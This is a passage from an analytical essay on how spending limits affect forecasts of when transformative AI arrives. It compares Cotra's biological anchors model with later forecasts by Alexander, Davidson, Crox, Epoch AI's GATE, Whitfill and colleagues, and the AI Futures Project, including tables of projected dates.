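Two funders with the same research compute then have equally good algorithms, so the funder with the lower ceiling has to wait until it can afford as many FLOP as the other funder used. Only cheaper chips and GDP growth can raise the amount it can afford. With price-performance growing 1.4-fold a year, a tenfold lower ceiling delays arrival by 6.3 years, four times as long as when algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of research compute.

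Part of the increase comes from slower algorithmic progress for everyone. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in which 1% more research input eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 0.95%. If computation is the only research input, algorithms improve 1.4-fold a year once spending has levelled off, which is also Cotra's default rate. This slower progress lengthens the delay from a tenfold lower ceiling from 1.6 to 3.2 years, even if the two funders share all their algorithms. The rest of the 6.3 years arises because the funder with the lower ceiling also does a tenth as much research.

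New algorithms depend on researchers' labour as well as computation. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give labour about two-thirds of the weight and note that OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. If staff kept growing at that rate after compute spending levelled off, a tenfold lower ceiling would delay arrival by about 3.9 years. Few companies could keep hiring that fast for decades on a budget that grew only with GDP, but AI systems that do research could supply the extra labour, which would shorten the delay.

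The next table applies both assumptions to the three requirements. Spending, price-performance and the largest run again start from Grok 4 and grow at recent rates. In the last two columns, computation is the only research input and algorithms adjust to it immediately.

| Requirement with 2025 algorithms | Steady 3× a year, 1% ceiling | Steady 3× a year, 0.15% ceiling | Algorithms follow compute, 1% ceiling | Algorithms follow compute, 0.15% ceiling |
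|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ FLOP | 2029.3 | 2029.3 | 2029.2 | 2029.2 |
| 10³⁴ | 2032.3 | 2033.4 | 2032.1 | 2036.2 |
| 10³⁶ | 2035.2 | 2036.5 | 2037.5 | 2042.7 |

The two assumptions give nearly the same dates until spending levels off, so the rapid algorithmic progress of recent years doesn't show which is right. After that, the FLOP used in the largest training run grow 3.3 times more slowly on a logarithmic scale. *Slowdown After 2028* uses a separate argument to reach a similar forecast, that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. The dates in the last column may be somewhat late, because algorithmic progress would take time to slow.

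*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers evidence against a strong link between spending and algorithmic innovation. Barnett listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation the original researchers had used. About half would have been possible with only eight H100 chips, or with no more FLOP than training GPT-2 took. A quarter needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work, though testing them could still require many chips at once.

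On these figures, even the lowest company ceiling would leave plenty of money for experiments. But Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. The study also excludes the private innovations of the companies that train the largest models. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the FLOP required grew about 2.5-fold a year, which would bring the median to 10²⁴ in 2028. If that growth continued until 2043, a typical innovation would take about 10³⁰ FLOP. With the 2020 defaults, that is a twentieth of the largest run that a 1% ceiling allows in that year, but half of the largest run at 0.1%. A trend extended that far is unreliable, but it suggests that a low ceiling could start to slow research even if it would not have done so in the past.

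The size of a run may also affect how much its developer gains from a given algorithm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains were far smaller in small runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have amounted to only a factor of 20, compared with the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies. A funder with a lower ceiling could therefore fall behind by more than the ratio of the budgets, even with the same algorithms. However, the experiments used tiny models, so they do not show how large this effect would be between two very large runs.

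Whether the short or long delay applies depends partly on why the ceiling changes. Pooling companies' hardware raises the ceiling for one run from about 0.15% to 0.64% of GDP without adding research compute. If both the old and new ceilings bind, this brings arrival forward by about one year if algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of spending, and by about two years if their progress follows total compute spending. A lasting slump in AI investment would instead reduce compute for both research and final runs. Halving both would delay arrival by less than six months if algorithms improve steadily, but by almost two years if their progress depends on compute.

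## Spending limits in later forecasts and the dates they gave

Later forecasters kept Cotra's method of comparing affordable computation with required computation, but few kept the 1% ceiling. Some lowered the percentage or assumed spending would rise more slowly. Others limited the share of the world's chips that one training run could use, or replaced the ceiling with a company's own spending plan. Their dates run from 2027 to about 2090, although most of that spread comes from inputs other than spending.

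### Lower ceilings and slower ramps in Cotra's own model

In 2022, Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological anchors* that a spending ceiling of 1% of national GDP sounded "really high" and put 0.1% into Cotra's spreadsheet instead. He changed four other inputs at the same time.

| Input | Cotra | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Spending ceiling | 1% of GDP | 0.1% of GDP |
| GDP growth | 3% a year | 2% a year |
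| Price of computation halves | Every 2.5 years | Every 3.5 years |
| Training requirement halves | Every 2 to 3.5 years | Every 1.5 years |
| Weights on the anchors | Most on the three brain-sized networks | 20% each, with none on the genome |

Together these changes moved the median from 2052 to about 2065, which Alexander considered a small effect. Four of the anchors still gave dates between 2030 and 2070. The long-horizon and evolution anchors implied that transformative AI would probably not arrive this century.

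The ceiling's share of the 13-year shift is unknown, because Alexander never changed the ceiling alone. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress, which moved the date in the opposite direction. By the delay formula, at his growth rates, a tenfold lower ceiling delays arrival by at most 3.4 years while algorithms are still improving, and by 10.6 years once they have reached their limit. With a halving time of 1.5 years, algorithms would reach their limit of three orders of magnitude of improvement in 15 years, long before 2065. As a rough estimate, the lower ceiling could therefore explain anything from very little of the shift to most of it.

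Alexander didn't say whose spending would stop at 0.1% of GDP, but the figure suits a company, since it is slightly below the central estimate of 0.15% for a single company's largest run. Elsewhere in the same essay, he judged that Google could afford a $100 billion run in 2040, which is well above the roughly $32 billion his ceiling would allow that year with 2% growth.

The 2022 forecasting tournament tested the spending ramp instead. Using the superforecasters' median answers in Cotra's model lowered the probability that someone could afford the computation from about 46% to 20% by 2050, and from 78% to 60% by 2100. Hadshar also ran the model with both ends of the superforecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The most aggressive inputs gave a 32% probability by 2050 and a median of about 2065, while the most conservative gave 7% and a median after 2100.

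The 2050 figures show why spending mattered most. The superforecasters' answers imply that the largest training run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million, while Cotra's model gives about $500 billion, or 1,700 times as much. Their figures for FLOP per dollar that year differ by a factor of only about 70. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithmic progress, with a halving time of 1.6 years.

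The superforecasters' spending path would not reach 1% of GDP until about 2190, so the ceiling does not affect their dates. Their answers also do not imply any particular funder. Many large companies could pay $300 million, and the low figure reflects a belief about what they would choose to spend. That belief soon proved wrong when xAI's 2025 training run for Grok 4 cost about $400 million in 2020 dollars, more than the superforecasters' answers imply for 2050.

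With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of 2090 for transformative AI and a probability of about 35% that it arrives by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters themselves gave a median probability of 3.75% for arrival by 2070. They evidently doubted other parts of the model as well, so their low spending figures explain only some of their scepticism.

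### A limit on the share of the world's chips

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's model in two main ways. Investment speeds up once people notice what AI can do, and AI systems help with research and raise economic growth before anyone has trained the target system. That target is AI that could do essentially all cognitive work as well as a human professional, which Davidson assumed would take about ten times as much training computation as Cotra's transformative AI.

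Davidson split the spending term into two factors:

spending on the largest run = world spending on computation × share of that computation used in the run

Both factors change at what Davidson called "wake up", when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. After that, world spending on computation doubles every three years. He based this rate on the chip industry's past growth, the time needed to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. The share used in the largest run grows much faster at first. Davidson put its growth at about threefold a year, but the percentage he gave beside that figure implies about twofold.

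The largest training run's share of the world's computation cannot grow for long. Davidson estimated that it had room to rise by three to four orders of magnitude in 2023, but would have room for only one or two by 2030. A few years after wake-up, the largest run uses about 10% of the world's computation and can then grow only as fast as world spending. In a simplified version of the model without AI automation, this limit slows the growth of effective compute from about 0.7 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

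The model also caps the cost of a run at about 1% of gross world product. In 2026 that would be $1.2 trillion, more than the AI industry's capital expenditure for the year, so only a worldwide consortium could plausibly pay it. But Davidson noted that the simulations usually reach their target before runs become that large. The limit on the share of chips therefore affects the date more than the cost cap does.

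A single funder could only just reach a 10% share. OpenAI and Anthropic each used about that much or slightly less at the end of 2025, so either would have had to put nearly all its compute into one run. A tenth of the industry's yearly hardware costs is roughly $50 billion to $100 billion in 2026 dollars, depending on how quickly the hardware loses value. This is close to the central ceilings for a company, a state and a consortium, even though Davidson based the 10% share on the supply of chips rather than on any funder's finances.

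Davidson used the same distribution of training requirements as Cotra and obtained a median of 2043, compared with 2053 for the original model. He attributed about six years of the difference to AI speeding up research and economic growth, and about two years to faster growth in spending. Other changes made the forecast date later. At Cotra's rates of progress, raising the ceiling from 1% of GDP to 1% of GWP could also bring the date forward by up to about two years, but this can explain little of the difference between the two medians because Davidson's runs seldom reach the ceiling.

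The training requirement still affected the forecast date far more than spending did. Davidson's median requirement was about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. When he lowered it to 10³¹, the median date moved from 2043 to about 2034.

In this model, money pays for chip and software research as well as the final run. Davidson estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research produces about five doublings of price-performance. For software, each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. A funder who spends less on research therefore also slows the progress in chips and algorithms that would otherwise make up for a small budget. The model also lets AI-driven economic growth raise spending, which Cotra's ceiling does not. If AI raises GDP growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run also grows four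 percentage points faster.

Davidson acknowledged that the model has no account of investors' incentives. Investment jumps at wake-up because he judged that it would, and the model includes no check on whether any company could earn the money back. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know what a particular funder would do, because the model applies the same curve to a company with a four-month lead and a government in a crisis.

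Davidson's date for the jump also looks too late now. Alexander's 2023 review of the model on Astral Codex Ten gives Davidson's guess for wake-up as about 2034 and calls it far too conservative. Alexander was unsure whether wake-up had already happened, since nobody was funding AI on a wartime footing. Davidson's wartime rate is only 26% a year, but by early 2026 the largest technology companies' capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year. Investment has therefore grown much faster than Davidson expected even after wake-up, whether or not AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks.

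### The same model with a financial slowdown

John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 and added an explicit financial limit. He calculated that if training computation kept growing about fourfold a year, each leading developer would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres by around 2030. Serving users would cost about as much again, bringing the total close to $1 trillion. He thought companies would be unlikely to spend that much unless they seemed very close to their goal, so he assumed that growth in computation would slow from fourfold a year to about 2.5-fold by 2030.

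The implied funder is one large developer whose investors gradually become reluctant. There is no fixed ceiling, and the ramp simply becomes less steep.

Two other changes affected the date much more. The version of Davidson's model that Crox started from gave 2040 for AI able to automate the whole economy. Using Epoch AI's estimates of recent growth in computation and algorithms moved this to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research work, which implied a training requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox then worked out separate scenarios that included the slowdown, and settled on around 2030.

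The slowdown probably delayed the central scenario by less than half a year. If growth falls to 3.25-fold, 3-fold and 2.75-fold in three successive years, the final run is 2.4 times smaller than it would have been with steady fourfold growth. Effective compute was growing about eightfold a year by then, enough to make up the difference in about five months. A financial limit that tightens gradually has little effect on a forecast date only a few years away.

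In Crox's conservative scenario, which has a much tighter spending limit, growth in computation slows to 1.5-fold a year by the early 2030s, and the data centres that train the leading models of 2035 cost only about $15 billion. Full automation arrives in the mid-2030s. The scenario also assumes slower algorithmic progress and a higher training requirement, so the delay can't be attributed to the spending limit alone.

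Actual spending already makes that scenario look too low. Crox's central scenario assumed that developers would train on clusters worth about $10 billion in 2027. The hardware for GPT-6 Astra probably cost about that much in 2026, and spending would have to grow very little from there to reach a $15 billion cluster by 2035.

### Investment chosen for its return

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) derives investment from its expected benefits, which Davidson did not do. It is an economic simulation in which an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, data centres, research and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner tries to maximise the total value of consumption over time, giving future consumption less weight than present consumption.

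The planner therefore keeps investing in AI as long as another dollar raises the value of future consumption by more than it lowers the value of consumption today. Spending is not capped at a fixed percentage of GDP. As AI automates more tasks, output rises, which makes further investment more affordable and more worthwhile.

Adjustment costs slow it down instead. They represent the difficulty of expanding quickly, for example when every buyer wants the same scarce equipment. In a common textbook form, which may differ from the one in *GATE*, adding I dollars of equipment to an existing stock worth K costs

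I + (φ ÷ 2) × I² ÷ K

where φ sets how severe the difficulty is. If φ is 1, expanding the stock by 10% in a year adds 5% to the bill, and doubling it adds 50%. A very large budget can still buy more hardware, but each further dollar buys less, as it would for a state entering a tight chip market.

Unlike any real funder, the planner never has to persuade lenders and counts every benefit to consumers as its own. In the break-even formula for a company, this would mean keeping 100% of the extra output instead of perhaps 5%, with no rival to end the company's lead. The planner's investment path is therefore closer to what a perfectly coordinated world would choose than to what a company or national government would spend.

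Epoch AI offers two optional settings that make the planner more realistic. One makes it ignore part of the wider benefit from research, as a company would if competitors could copy its discoveries. The other removes its perfect foresight, so it must learn from experience how much computation is needed for automation. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment. A forecaster could use the first setting to model a company, but would have to decide how much of the benefit the company ignores, which is as uncertain as choosing a spending ceiling.

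Users also set the training requirement and most other inputs, so *GATE* has no single arrival date to compare with Cotra's. In a review of the model, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that *GATE* also does not discuss how much computation goes to research experiments rather than to training and running models. That division accounts for most of the gap between a developer's yearly budget and the cost of its largest run.

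Actual investors, unlike the planner, risk bankruptcy. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and planned to spend roughly twice as much in 2026. They conclude that the firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. A planner can recover from a bad investment through the rest of the economy, but a bankrupt company stops investing. Fear of bankruptcy could therefore lower a company's spending ceiling well before the expected return does.

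### One company's own spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues forecast how AI's abilities would change if OpenAI's computation grew as the company itself projected. They measured ability by time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The research organisation METR found that the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

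Their main claim is that the time horizon grows in proportion to computation. If computation grows half as fast, so does the horizon. Both rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving the rate doubles the time between one doubling and the next. The argument has four steps:

1. The time horizon, Y, depends only on effective training compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. In symbols, Y = F(A × C), where F is an unknown function.
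2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments. The yearly gain in A is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the computation used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of E.
3. Training and experiments each take a roughly constant share of a company's research computation. C and A therefore both grow in proportion to the total.
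4. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and total research computation both grew at steady rates. Each 1% increase in effective compute must therefore have lengthened the horizon by about the same percentage throughout, which makes F a power law.

The result is

growth rate of time horizon = k × growth rate of research computation

where k is a constant that Whitfill and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's past models and spending. In the second step, algorithms take time to adjust to a change in experiments. At recent growth rates, half of the adjustment takes only a matter of months, so they left the delay out.

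The causal claim comes from the assumptions in the first three steps. Past trends alone could not establish it, because two quantities can both grow steadily without one driving the other, and a steady trend includes no slowdown whose effects could be studied.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the argument on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training computation. If F is a power law, plotting time horizon against training computation on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

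They had 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of computation. After they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they suspected this was because all the Llama models had trained on the same amount of text, an inefficient way to use a very large network. When they replaced each model's computation with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training result, the shared slope explained 95%.

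The fit is good, but the test is limited. Most time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues measured Llama directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does. They describe the evidence as consistent with their theory but not decisive. More importantly, the test held algorithms constant, so it supports the first step but doesn't show whether algorithms would improve more slowly if experiments grew more slowly. The size of the delay depends heavily on that second step.

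For the forecast, they reconstructed OpenAI's research computation from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. They then used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which the press reported in 2025. They assumed that computation would keep growing after 2030 at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030, and that price-performance would improve as it had since 2018. On this path, computation grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

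With the slowdown, AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, AI reaches the same milestone seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because AI reaches 80% reliability later than 50%, so more of the progress happens after the slowdown begins.

If growth falls to a third of its previous rate at the start of 2028, a milestone that was due one year later takes three years instead, a delay of two years. A milestone that was due three and a half years later takes ten and a half, a delay of seven. The delay between two binding ceilings in Cotra's model does not grow in this way.

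OpenAI's plan implies a specific funder, but the result applies to AI as a whole only if no other company moves ahead. Whitfill and colleagues chose OpenAI because its data were the most complete. Anthropic's compute spending has since grown faster than OpenAI's, and investors who lost confidence in one developer could back another. The leading models might then keep improving at the old rate for a while. But all developers depend on the same supply of chips and much of the same capital, so an industry-wide slowdown would be harder to escape.

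The forecast also depends on a plan that OpenAI made in 2025 and can revise. Whitfill and colleagues released an online tool that converts any projection of yearly spending into a projection of the time horizon. A forecaster could use it to compare a company's plan with a state programme, as long as the spending figures covered all research computation and not just the final training run.

### When AI does the research

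The main objection to this forecast is that AI itself could make algorithmic progress independent of growth in computation. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computation for experiments is the only scarce input to research. They acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more hardware. Their forecast would hold only until such a process began.

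Davidson considered this process more likely than not once AI could do all cognitive work. He illustrated it with a rough calculation, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces. He assumed that 20,000 researchers currently double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If later doublings become a hundred times harder, each one takes 4 million researcher-years. A developer that had trained a human-level system with 10³² FLOP could run about 100 million copies of it as researchers on a tenth of that hardware. Davidson estimated that they would complete the next doubling in about a month.

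The copies would still need to test their ideas, and some tests take months on large clusters. If experiments are the bottleneck, most of the 100 million researchers would be waiting for results, and Whitfill and colleagues would be nearly right. Economists describe this with a parameter for how easily one input can replace another, and Davidson chose a value at which unautomated tasks slow progress considerably but do not stop it. Barnett's finding that many published innovations needed little computation gives that choice some support.

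A spending limit would still matter if AI research were automated. Automated researchers run on hardware, so a developer with a tenth of the budget could run only about a tenth as many, and it would have fewer chips for experiments. Automation therefore weakens the argument that algorithmic progress must slow when spending does, but progress would still depend partly on the funder's budget.

The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, follows the leading developer and takes projected paths for the computation that company uses for training, experiments and running AI systems that do research. A spending limit therefore enters through these paths instead of through a fixed share of GDP. Chips that run AI researchers are unavailable for experiments, so a developer with a tight budget has to decide which of the two is scarcer, whereas Cotra's funder only has to pay for one training run.

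Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace every human researcher at a leading company will arrive in 2027, which leaves almost no time for a spending ceiling to take effect. Astra's final run probably cost between $400 million and $1.6 billion in 2026. Even if the cost of the largest run grows 2.4-fold the following year, it will be less than $4 billion, well below the low estimate of $10 billion for what one company could pay. Such AI would also arrive before the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues expect in 2028. If it arrives several years later than forecast, the slowdown could come first and delay it further.

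### Spending nearly right, algorithms badly wrong

In a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander examined why the date from Cotra's model now looked about twenty years too late. Using Crox's comparison of the forecasts with Epoch AI's data, he concluded that Cotra and Davidson had been close on willingness to spend and price-performance. He was impressed that they had more or less predicted the boom in data-centre construction. They had left out the growing length of training runs, but their large error was in algorithmic progress. They had expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it had improved by about 200%, or threefold.

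Over five years, the difference between those two rates compounds to a factor of 65. Judging by Grok 4's cost, Cotra's spending forecast for 2025 was off by a factor of only about 2.5. Alexander reports that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and at that rate a developer makes up a factor of 2.5 in less than five months.

Alexander contrasts that 10.7-fold growth with the 3.6-fold growth he says the forecasters expected. The 3.6-fold figure is less certain, because he also gives it as the actual growth of physical computation alone. Crox put the expected growth in Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold, and on either figure the forecasters were far too low.

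Alexander attributes the error to thin evidence. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't work directly on a task that nobody has achieved. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, and hard ones.

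The study's halving time of 16 months is equivalent to a gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this to 30%, but on a logarithmic scale that change accounts for less than a third of the gap between her assumption and the actual rate, so the study's own figure would also have been much too low.

The verdict on spending applies mainly to the years before 2025, when Cotra's slower ramp begins. If the cost of the largest run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach $32 billion in 2030 (in 2020 dollars), compared with $5.7 billion on Cotra's ramp. The 1% ceiling remains untested because no run has come close to it.

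Alexander also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who argued that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for inputs such as the halving time of prices, instead of ranges that changed over time. The same criticism applies to the spending ceiling. A forecaster unsure whether a company or a state will pay could give each some probability, instead of setting the ceiling at one percentage for every future.

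### The forecasts compared

The dates below refer to different targets, so the shift within a row is more informative than the difference between two rows.

| Forecast | What is limited | Limit | Implied funder | Date or shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Cost of the largest run | 1% of the largest economy's GDP | Companies at first, then a state | Median of 2050 |
| Alexander's test, 2022 | Cost of the largest run | 0.1% of GDP | A large company | 2052 to about 2065, with four other changes |
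| Tournament inputs, 2022 | Growth in the cost of a run | Doubling every 8.4 years from $35 million | None in particular | 2050 to about 2090, mostly from slower spending |
| Davidson, 2023 | Share of the world's computation, then cost of the run | About 10% of computation, then 1% of GWP | A leading developer using all its hardware, then a world consortium | 2053 to 2043, with about two years from faster spending |
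| Crox, 2025 | Growth in training computation | Fourfold a year, slowing to 2.5-fold | One leading developer | About 2030 |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Investment that no longer pays for itself | Costs that rise with the speed of expansion | A planner for the whole world economy | No single date |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Growth in one company's research computation | OpenAI's projections to 2030 | OpenAI | Month-long tasks: 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, seven years later at 80% |
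| AI Futures Project, 2026 | The leading developer's computation | A projected path | The leading developer | 2027 |
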